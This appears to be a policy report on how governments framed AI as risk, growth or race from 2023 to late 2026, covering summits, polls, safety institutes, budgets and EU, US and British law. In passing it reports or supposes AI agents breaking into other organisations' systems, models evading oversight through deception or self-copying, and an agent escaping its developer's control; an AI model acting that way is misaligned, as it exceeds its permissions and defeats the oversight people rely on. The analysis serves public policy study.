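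At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Ministers at the same summit described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley, even though the leaders' wording seemed to move away from safety. The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The ministers wanted to work with companies to define when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

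The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. Its signatories worried mainly about unequal access to AI, market concentration, energy use and the future of work (Prime Minister of Canada website, 2025). They launched a platform for AI in the public interest. In one short paragraph on safety, they praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". China, France and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025).

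Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, writes that the two governments thought the statement would slow innovation and that it did too little on security. The first complaint fits the growth framing and the second is closer to the risk framing, so a refusal to sign is poor evidence of how a government sees AI.

Four months later the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety" (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The leaders worried mainly about strain on power grids and about some people missing out on the technology. They wanted governments and small firms to adopt AI faster, and their flagship project was a "GovAI Grand Challenge" for the public sector (Shamir and Khullar 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*).

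Counting one word slightly exaggerates the change, because the G7 (2025) still asked for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" in its opening paragraph. But the leaders left out AI-assisted biological threats and deepfake fraud. In 2023, the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct asking developers to check whether their models could replicate themselves.

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 went further in the same direction. The problem was now that too few people might benefit from AI. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Bologa found neither "risk" nor "safety" in the declaration, which relies on voluntary measures and shared guidance. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that it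 is not binding. PTI's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) reports that Britain endorsed it, along with the United States and China.

Nine months later Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept:

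- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 on 27 and 28 November 2027. So far it is a British proposal with no signatories.

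| Text | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
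| G7, June 2025 | G7 leaders | Yes | Yes | Not a member |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The later New Delhi figure comes from Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), an Indian reference site.

These texts are an imperfect record of what governments believed. The host strongly influences the agenda, and a declaration that dozens of countries must accept tends to lose whatever one of them dislikes. In November 2025 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for a global compact on AI, with human oversight, "safety by design" and a ban on using AI for crime or terrorism (Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). Three months later, the declaration from his own summit did not include the word "safety". He may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that his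 government dropped the language to get more signatures.

Burnham's statement is blunter partly because he did not have to negotiate it. Following a single government over time is therefore safer than comparing one summit with the next. Britain organised Bletchley, endorsed New Delhi and now wants the Manchester Compact, all by its own choice.

### The turn to growth

Kraus found the same shift outside the summits. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies pledged to protect elections from AI, but nobody replaced the pledge when it expired at the end of that year. In 2025 NATO published a plan to "win the technology adoption race". Kraus also found that the G7's statements on AI from 2016 to 2018 were mostly enthusiastic, with some attention to bias and security, so the worry in the 2023 and 2024 texts was unusual.

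He puts the change of US administration first among the causes. Under President Biden, the United States introduced the first major UN resolution on AI, and companies' promises to the White House became the basis of the G7's code of conduct. Trump took office in January 2025, and within weeks his vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Some Republicans suspected that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing policies on speech and diversity. Other leaders, already dealing with Trump's tariffs, had good reason to avoid another dispute with him.

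This explains much of the American signature and some of the G7 text, but France had changed its position well before Trump won. In 2022 it proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued for voluntary self-regulation.

France now had a company to protect, the AI developer Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister under President Macron, warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. France opposed these rules, which might have cost Mistral a great deal, at about the same time as it signed the Bletchley Declaration. The two positions are easy to reconcile, since the declaration cost Mistral nothing.

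Britain's approach to AI changed under the same government. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a paper for the British think tank IPPR, report that ministers proposed AI legislation in July 2024, published the growth plan in January 2025 and had put off the legislation by June. Prime Minister Keir Starmer declared that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers", according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*.

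Kraus also cites competition with China as a cause. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model so good that Nvidia's shares suffered record losses, and one of Trump's donors called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The timing fits Kraus's explanation, but rivalry with China does not by itself make a government stop talking about risk. Biden had also treated China as a rival and tightened controls on chip exports, while he talked to Xi about AI and led international work on safety.

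Countries other than the United States and China feared being left behind by both. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else.

Shamir and Khullar suggest instead that AI became so useful that governments started competing to profit from it. But rapid progress had the opposite effect in 2023, when ChatGPT's success frightened governments into holding the Bletchley summit, and again in Britain in 2026. Rapid progress may explain why governments keep returning to the subject, but not which framing they choose.

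### What the public feared

If governments simply followed public opinion, they should have become more cautious in 2025. Powell and Jung write that AI had become one of the three most feared risks, up from tenth in 2022. They report that 34 per cent of people in Britain named it, behind climate change (49 per cent) and war (48 per cent).

The figures come from a poll by Public First for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described by Murphy (2025) in *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)*. The firm questioned 2,011 people online between 28 October and 5 November 2024, just before the turn to growth. The last day of the survey was the day Americans elected Trump for the second time. Murphy's announcement doesn't include the wording of the question or the 2022 baseline. Powell and Jung describe the answers as risks "in the world" in one place and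 "for humanity" in another.

The wording matters, because surveys on the subject give very different answers:

| Survey | People | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, late 2024 | 2,011 in Britain | Top risks | 34% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | British adults | Name three likely causes of human extinction within 100 years, without a list | 9% |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters in the US | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% said yes |
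| Jain, same poll | The same voters | Name your top two political issues | 6% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 300 in the US | Name three possible causes of human extinction within 100 years, without a list | 24% |

Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (October 2024) dates from almost the same time as the Public First poll, but its figure is about a quarter as high. Part of the difference is that it asked about extinction, which is narrower than risk in general. If Public First showed people a list, that could explain much of the rest, since a list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of.

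Polls show the direction of public concern about AI more clearly than its level. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), which used the same question each year, reports that the share of Britons who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten points between 2022 and 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) found wide support for safety testing across nine countries that year. Governments shifted their focus to growth despite these views. Public opinion was mixed, though. Kraus cites Ipsos polling in which the share of people in France and Germany who expected AI products to do more good than harm rose by ten points between 2022 and 2024.

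The American poll suggests why fear had so little effect. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues, drawing on political science research, that when voters rank an issue low, officials, companies and institutions largely decide policy. A government can then choose growth or caution with little risk of losing votes.

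Public opinion also does little to explain why Britain and the United States now disagree. In Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Americans were more likely to mention AI unprompted than Britons had been in the Rethink Priorities survey, which doesn't suggest that Americans are less afraid. The comparison is rough, because the surveys used different samples and the American one had only 300 people, so its figure could easily be five points too high or too low.

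### The events of 2026

Britain's turn back took about four months, and the order of events rules out some explanations:

- **July:** Burnham becomes prime minister. In the same month, OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- **Summer:** Security tests find 407 weaknesses in nine British government organisations, one of which would let an attacker alter the code of a major digital service.
- **October:** The heads of the intelligence agencies brief the cabinet on AI.
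- **9 November:** Burnham's office still puts AI's benefits first in its summary of his call with Macron.
- **27 November:** The Department for Work and Pensions takes services offline after an attack.
- **28 and 29 November:** Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AISI's directors write their letter.
- **30 November:** Burnham calls for the Manchester Compact.

According to a Times report summarised by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ warned the cabinet that AI could become one of the largest threats to national security if used by hostile states, terrorists or lone extremists. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told ministers that nothing deserved more of their attention. One minister compared the moment with the early weeks of Covid-19 and the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments saw warning signs and did too little.

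The Times added that the briefing was part of a roughly annual review and was not prompted by any imminent danger. McCallum still chose to emphasise AI, when he could have emphasised Russia or terrorism.

The same report says the government already planned to use the Manchester summit to seek a global code on AI. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter both came later, so they cannot have given Burnham the idea. They probably strengthened his language, given how his office had described AI on 9 November.

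The effects of the new prime minister and the summer's incidents are harder to separate, since he took office in July, the same month the incidents occurred. A new leader can drop a predecessor's priorities without admitting a mistake, even when the same party stays in office. But Burnham does not seem to have taken office with this plan. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become prominent since he took office, The Straits Times reported. Most likely, the incidents gave him the reason to change course, and being new to the job made it easier.

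Some of the pressure from industry had also shifted towards regulation. In 2023 Mistral's co-founder had warned that rules could kill the company. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing laws on risk assessment, testing, audits and the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK. Burnham spoke to him the same month. Such support makes rules easier for a minister to propose, though it does not prove that they are good.

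| Explanation | Turn to growth by 2025 | Britain's turn back in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Fits the United States; France moved earlier, and Britain moved under one government | Fits in part; the new prime minister took months to change emphasis |
| Industry pressure | Fits France well | Fits in part; a leading developer now wanted rules |
| Competition with China | Fits the timing, but the rivalry was older | Does not fit; the rivalry had not ended |
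| Public opinion | Does not fit; fear had risen | Fits weakly; fear had been high for years |
| Events and briefings | Fits in part, with DeepSeek and rising revenues | Fits best |

Industry pressure and events come closest to fitting both turns, but only because each can push a government either way. Citing "events" explains very little without specifying which ones. A more specific claim is that governments follow the most vivid recent news. In early 2025 that news was about a Chinese breakthrough and a great deal of money, and in 2026 it was about AI agents breaking into other people's computers. If this is right, and 2027 passes without serious incidents, Britain should drift back towards a focus on growth before the Manchester summit.

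### What Kraus could not foresee

Kraus warned in August 2025 that leaders who neglected AI's dangers might later find themselves "scrambling to act under intense time pressure". That describes Burnham's position fairly well, since he has proposed an agreement for November 2027 while admitting that the world cannot wait that long. Kraus also pointed out that AI had no international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency and no reliable way to verify that states keep their promises, and it still has neither.

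Most of his examples were of people, such as criminals and autocrats, using AI to do harm, and he mentioned loss of control only briefly. He could not have known that the incidents that caused alarm in 2026 would begin inside AI companies, in tests meant to make the technology safer.

He also counted AI's growing record of success as a reason for optimism, which was reasonable at the time. A year later, further success had made some governments more nervous, because the skills that made agents worth paying for also let them break into other organisations' systems. He expected the Trump administration to treat any discussion of AI risk with suspicion. It continued to reject regulation but also opened talks with China on AI safety.

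His wider argument may still hold, because he wrote about liberal democracies in general and Britain is so far the clearest case of one that has turned back. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in 2027, and Bologa expects the series to stay focused on growth and competition.

### Why Washington and London disagree

The incidents involved American companies, and news of them reached Washington promptly. But a government that already wanted international rules could see the incidents as a reason to hurry, while one that feared China could see them as a reason to keep control of the technology at home.

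The two governments also have different interests. Most of the leading developers are American, so strict common rules would fall mainly on American companies and might shrink the country's lead. Britain has less of a lead to protect, and it has more to gain from an agreement because its own laws barely reach foreign developers. A British minister therefore gives up less by supporting the Manchester Compact than an American one would, even if they agree about the danger.

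The advice a government receives also affects how it frames AI. Burnham could quote a letter from his own government's testers, whose institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Trump distrusts international bodies, and Kraus lists several agreements that Trump left or tried to leave in his first term, including the Paris climate accord. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

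That is a serious obstacle for the compact. The United States did not attend the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, partly because of disagreements with the host, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* explains. But it chose AI as a focus for its 2026 G20 presidency, and AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting.

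In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry where they discussed AI governance. He sees this as proof that cooperation can survive great-power competition. But the United States was restricting China's access to chips during some of those years, so the wording of G20 documents is weak evidence that members were showing restraint.

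Burnham will probably have to choose between a compact that many countries sign and one with demanding requirements. Trump might accept a voluntary text that goes little further than the White House accord. He would find it much harder to accept a duty to report incidents to foreign governments or to let foreign experts inspect a model. India won 91 endorsements for a declaration that had no firm requirements on testing, disclosure or liability, and Burnham's second and third guardrails concern testing and disclosure.

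## How a framing becomes institutions, budgets and law

A prime minister's warning changes little until a department has the responsibility, money and powers to act on it. Burnham wants other countries to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, but his own government's testers at AISI have no legal right to access a model.

The way a government frames a problem can influence which department leads on it. That department tends to use the tools it already has, and those tools determine what evidence its officials collect. Ministers then rely on that evidence when they make the next decision about institutions, budgets or law.

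### Three responses to one model

Suppose a developer tells a government that its new model can find and exploit flaws in hospital networks.

A government that puts risk first would probably assign a new AI model to a safety institute or a cyber security agency. Officials would test the model on simulated networks before its release and ask the developer to report any later incidents. After a year they would have test scores and a list of incidents. This evidence mostly shows what can go wrong, which gives them a reason to ask for more testing.

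Under the growth framing, a business or technology ministry would lead. It would fund trials and keep the rules light, because the model can also help hospitals find flaws in their own systems. The Cabinet Office says two pilots with frontier AI have helped the British government find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its systems. A ministry that counts repaired flaws has good reason to fund more pilots, but its figures don't show how often the same model helped an intruder.

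Under the race framing, the case would go to defence, intelligence or trade officials. They would want access to the model before anyone else, keep their test results secret and use export controls to stop a rival state from getting it. Their evidence would be a classified estimate of who is ahead, which outsiders could not check. Officials could use it to justify haste whatever it showed, because they can treat a small lead as an emergency and a large one as something to protect.

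Each response can therefore reinforce itself. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe earlier research that found a similar "lock-in" in AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to that research, once a government has invested in AI and promised results, it needs the investment to pay off.

Officials can break the pattern by funding research that might embarrass them. In October 2026 the British finance ministry, which has strong reasons to favour growth, gave an extra £23 million over three years to an institute that studies how AI affects jobs and living standards as well as productivity.

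### What happened to Anthropic's models

The United States used all three responses within a few weeks in 2026, and Anthropic's models were the main cause. In April the company limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May, then called it off because he worried it would weaken America's lead over China.

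Trump signed a softer version of the AI safety order on 2 June. Officials had cut the maximum government review period before a model's release from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Testing models before release fits the risk framing, but participation is voluntary and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing", which fits the growth framing. Other parts fit the race framing better. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that security officials would set a classified benchmark and help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early, although the order contains no criteria for choosing them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency would design the scheme, while the Commerce Department, which houses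 the American testing institute, would only advise.

Ten days later, Commerce used a much stronger tool of its own, export controls. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

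The government was apparently concerned that someone could bypass a safeguard and use Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that two days earlier the company had called for a government power to block unacceptably risky models. A company can consistently support such a power and still object to the evidence behind a particular decision.

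On 26 June the US Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department based the controls on a law about technologies essential to national security and on rules against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence, powers that nobody had used in this way before.

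The worry was largely about misuse, which belongs to the risk framing, but the government responded with export controls, a tool from the race framing. It did so partly because Commerce already had export powers, while no federal agency had a general power to block a dangerous model. As a result, the government demanded a licence for foreign access just after ruling out compulsory licences for releasing models, and it took a product off the market faster than most safety regulators could.

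Secrecy then affected the evidence others had. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

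Anthropic had already released one model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving AISI access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access at the time of release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Britain announced on 12 October that it had regained access to the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When the US government frames AI as a race, Britain can therefore be left without some of the evidence it needs for its own policy on risk.

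### What the renamed institutes dropped

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and both removed the word "safety" from the name in 2025. Britain changed the name first, on 14 February. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the renamed AI Security Institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

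Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". This was nearly true for cyberattacks, since the institute kept testing models for such abilities. But Kraus points out that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, so someone harmed by a biased benefits system had lost a possible source of evidence.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute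 in Move to Rebrand* reports that it also gained the task of looking for hidden weaknesses in rivals' AI systems. Kraus adds that it was also to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

Names are poor evidence of what an institution works on. In 2026 the US government also dropped "safety" from the name of a related group, the AI Safety Consortium, through which about 280 companies, universities and other organisations advise on standards. Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists risks, bias, and chemical and biological security among the subjects of the consortium's six new working groups.

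The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late September 2026, Trump told departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

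A change in who directs the centre's senior officials may matter more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration planned to move three of them from the Commerce Department to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Officials close to the president can act faster, but they may find it harder to publish a result that he dislikes.

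### Comparing the budgets

AISI received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The American centre gets about $10 million, or roughly £7.5 million at the exchange rate of late October 2026, so AISI has eight or nine times as much. Because the American economy is also about eight times as large as Britain's, Britain spends around 70 times as much on its institute relative to the size of its economy.

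The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in testing, because the National Security Agency also assesses frontier models and its spending on this is secret. AISI does more of its work in one place, with over a hundred technical experts.

Spending on growth is much larger in both countries. In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, set aside £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan over about four years. The next month the US Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to spend by the end of September 2026 on preparing scientific data and building AI models for science.

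| Public spending | Sum announced | Rough sum per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £240 million | £66 million |
| American testing centre | $10 million a year | £7.5 million |
| Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2 billion | £500 million |
| US Energy Department, AI for science | $150 million | £90 million |

Even if AISI's £240 million came out of the £2 billion, the rest would be about £440 million a year, six to seven times AISI's annual budget. The American ratio is at least twelve to one, and the last row covers only one of many federal programmes. A supercomputer costs far more than a team of testers, so these ratios do not prove that governments care little about risk.

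New money is a better guide to changing priorities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out a package worth about £621 million, announced in October. Around £415 million of it was for security:

- £165 million to detect and treat biological threats, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab;
- £120 million more for AISI;
- £130 million for two projects that use AI to strengthen cyber defences.

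The other £206 million was for growth and British technology, including investment in AI companies, chip design and local adoption. The division is approximate, because some of the cyber money will go to British start-ups and some of the growth money will pay for research on AI security.

Two-thirds of the package was therefore for security, although the Treasury presented it largely as a plan for prosperity. The Treasury argued that Britain would gain economically only if hospitals, businesses and public services could withstand attacks. A classification based on the announcement's opening lines would put it under growth, even though most of the money was for addressing risk.

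Developers still have far more money than the officials who test their models. Anthropic had over $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. AISI's annual budget would have covered less than three days of that. Anthropic and OpenAI are also giving the new biosecurity programme free use of their models, worth up to £200 million. This will help the programme's scientists but make the government more dependent on companies it may need to restrain.

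### The EU's AI Act

The EU has the most detailed law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and treated AI much as it treats lifts or medical devices. A maker must meet safety requirements before selling a product, with stricter requirements for more dangerous uses. The Act also protects fundamental rights by banning some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment.

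This design did not suit general-purpose models, so legislators added rules for them and a stricter category for those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in that category if its abilities are among the most advanced and could affect public health, safety, security, rights or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

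The cyberattack model would almost certainly qualify. Its developer would have to test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

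Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. It has the advantage that a developer can measure it before training ends, whereas nobody can test a model's hacking skills until the model exists. But a fixed line covers more models every year. If the computing power behind leading models grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to increase tenfold is:

t = log 10 / log *g*

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, which means it grows tenfold in 1.4 to 1.7 years. A compute threshold that only the largest models cross today will therefore cover fairly ordinary ones before long. Better training methods may also let a developer build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

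The EU has delayed many of its other AI rules. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready and that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

The EU's delays complicate the claim that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. The EU kept its rules for the most powerful models on schedule and postponed protection against biased hiring, as critics would predict. But the reasons it gave were practical and economic, and came from the framing of AI as a source of growth.

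### Laws in the American states

Congress rejected the Trump administration's proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules and has not passed a general AI law. States have passed their own laws instead. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and over 131 by 2024.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The act also gives legal protection to staff who raise concerns.

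New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has used civil rights law to address a different problem, discrimination at work. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that discriminates in hiring or promotion, and must tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. The Illinois rule would help a rejected job applicant, but it would not protect a hospital from the cyberattack model.

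The table shows what a developer would face if its model caused a reportable incident.

| Place | Developer's deadline for reporting | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
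| Britain | No general duty | None |

For a company with $20 billion in sales, the highest European fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a hospital without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it.

### Britain's measures and the missing bill

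In July 2024 Britain's Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Some 20 months later it had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

In August 2026 Narayan, a British minister, said the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). Soon afterwards he told a party conference event that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

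That argument is weak. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer can buy licences for its training material. A developer that doesn't is more likely to face a civil claim from copyright owners than a criminal charge. Copyright law also doesn't stop a British hospital from using a model trained in California, or from being attacked with one.

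On 12 October Narayan said the government would consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), compared the task with factory safety. He said Parliament's early laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833.

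His comparison supports funding AISI, but the factory inspectors had a legal power that AISI lacks. They could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while AISI's scientists need a developer's agreement. In September 2026 a foreign government was able to interrupt the scientists' access.

After Burnham appeared before MPs on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The committee should make it easier to settle disputes between departments that want growth and those that worry about security. Its task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so it won't necessarily give priority to reducing risk. His office also said that the Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI and defending public services, though this sum may include much of the October package.

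The main legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed. It would require health, energy and water services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. The government plans to add a commitment to review whether its own services should follow the same rules. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made that question more urgent.

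If the cyberattack model broke into a hospital, the hospital would therefore have a day to report it, while the company that built the model would have no matching duty. This makes sense if the aim is to protect essential services from any attacker. It is less useful for learning that a model has escaped its developer's control, because the hospital may not know what attacked it.

In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that does deal with the developers. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would ban any "artificial superintelligence", defined as AI that could seriously damage national security by making the authorities unable to do their jobs. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says it would also restrict the resources developers need to build such a system. But backbench bills rarely become law, and this one has no government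 support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

### Whether framing causes policy

Framing AI as a risk does not lead directly to binding law. British officials included AI in their risk documents in 2023, and the government hosted the Bletchley summit that year and promised legislation in 2024. More than three years after AI first appeared in those documents, Britain has no statute on frontier models. The EU, which started with product safety and rights, now has the power to take a dangerous model off the market.

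The two governments have different powers, which explains much of this. The EU has strong powers to set common rules for products sold in its single market, but national security remains the job of its member states. Presenting AI as a product therefore gave the Commission a clear right to act. Britain has an intelligence service and a national budget, so its ministers could quickly set up and fund a testing institute. A developer would also give up far more sales by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain, so strict rules are less risky for the EU.

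The American states also fit the theory poorly. Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of all 18 state committees that had published their findings on AI. The committees emphasized benefits more than risks in every sector and often discussed the risks only briefly. Yet state legislators have passed many AI laws. The study covers committees rather than the legislators who voted, so it is only weak evidence that a growth framing can coexist with regulation.

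California shows that the design of a law can matter even when the framing stays the same. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed another a year later, though both dealt with catastrophic harm. The first would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm, while the second mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents.

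Framing seems to influence the kind of action a government takes. Concern about security led Britain to test AI models for hacking and weapons capabilities and to drop bias from its AI institute's work. The EU's concern with rights led to rules on AI in recruitment that a security agency probably would not have written. The American government's concern with China led it to consider foreign access to Anthropic's models before it had any general rule for domestic users.

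Even this pattern does not prove that the language caused the policy. An event can change both, as Mythos Preview apparently did in Washington. Ministers may also choose their words to suit a policy they already want. The Treasury, for example, could defend the same biosecurity spending as protection against a catastrophe or as support for a growing industry.

Timing offers a slightly better test. After Britain's emphasis shifted towards risk in late 2026, money and a cabinet committee followed within about two months, but no frontier AI bill did. A prime minister can create a committee in a day, but a bill needs drafting, parliamentary time and votes, so its absence in December 2026 is little evidence of whether Burnham's warning had an effect. If there is still no bill when the G20 meets in Manchester a year later, it will be much harder to argue that risk framing leads to law.

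### Does risk regulation take AI for granted?

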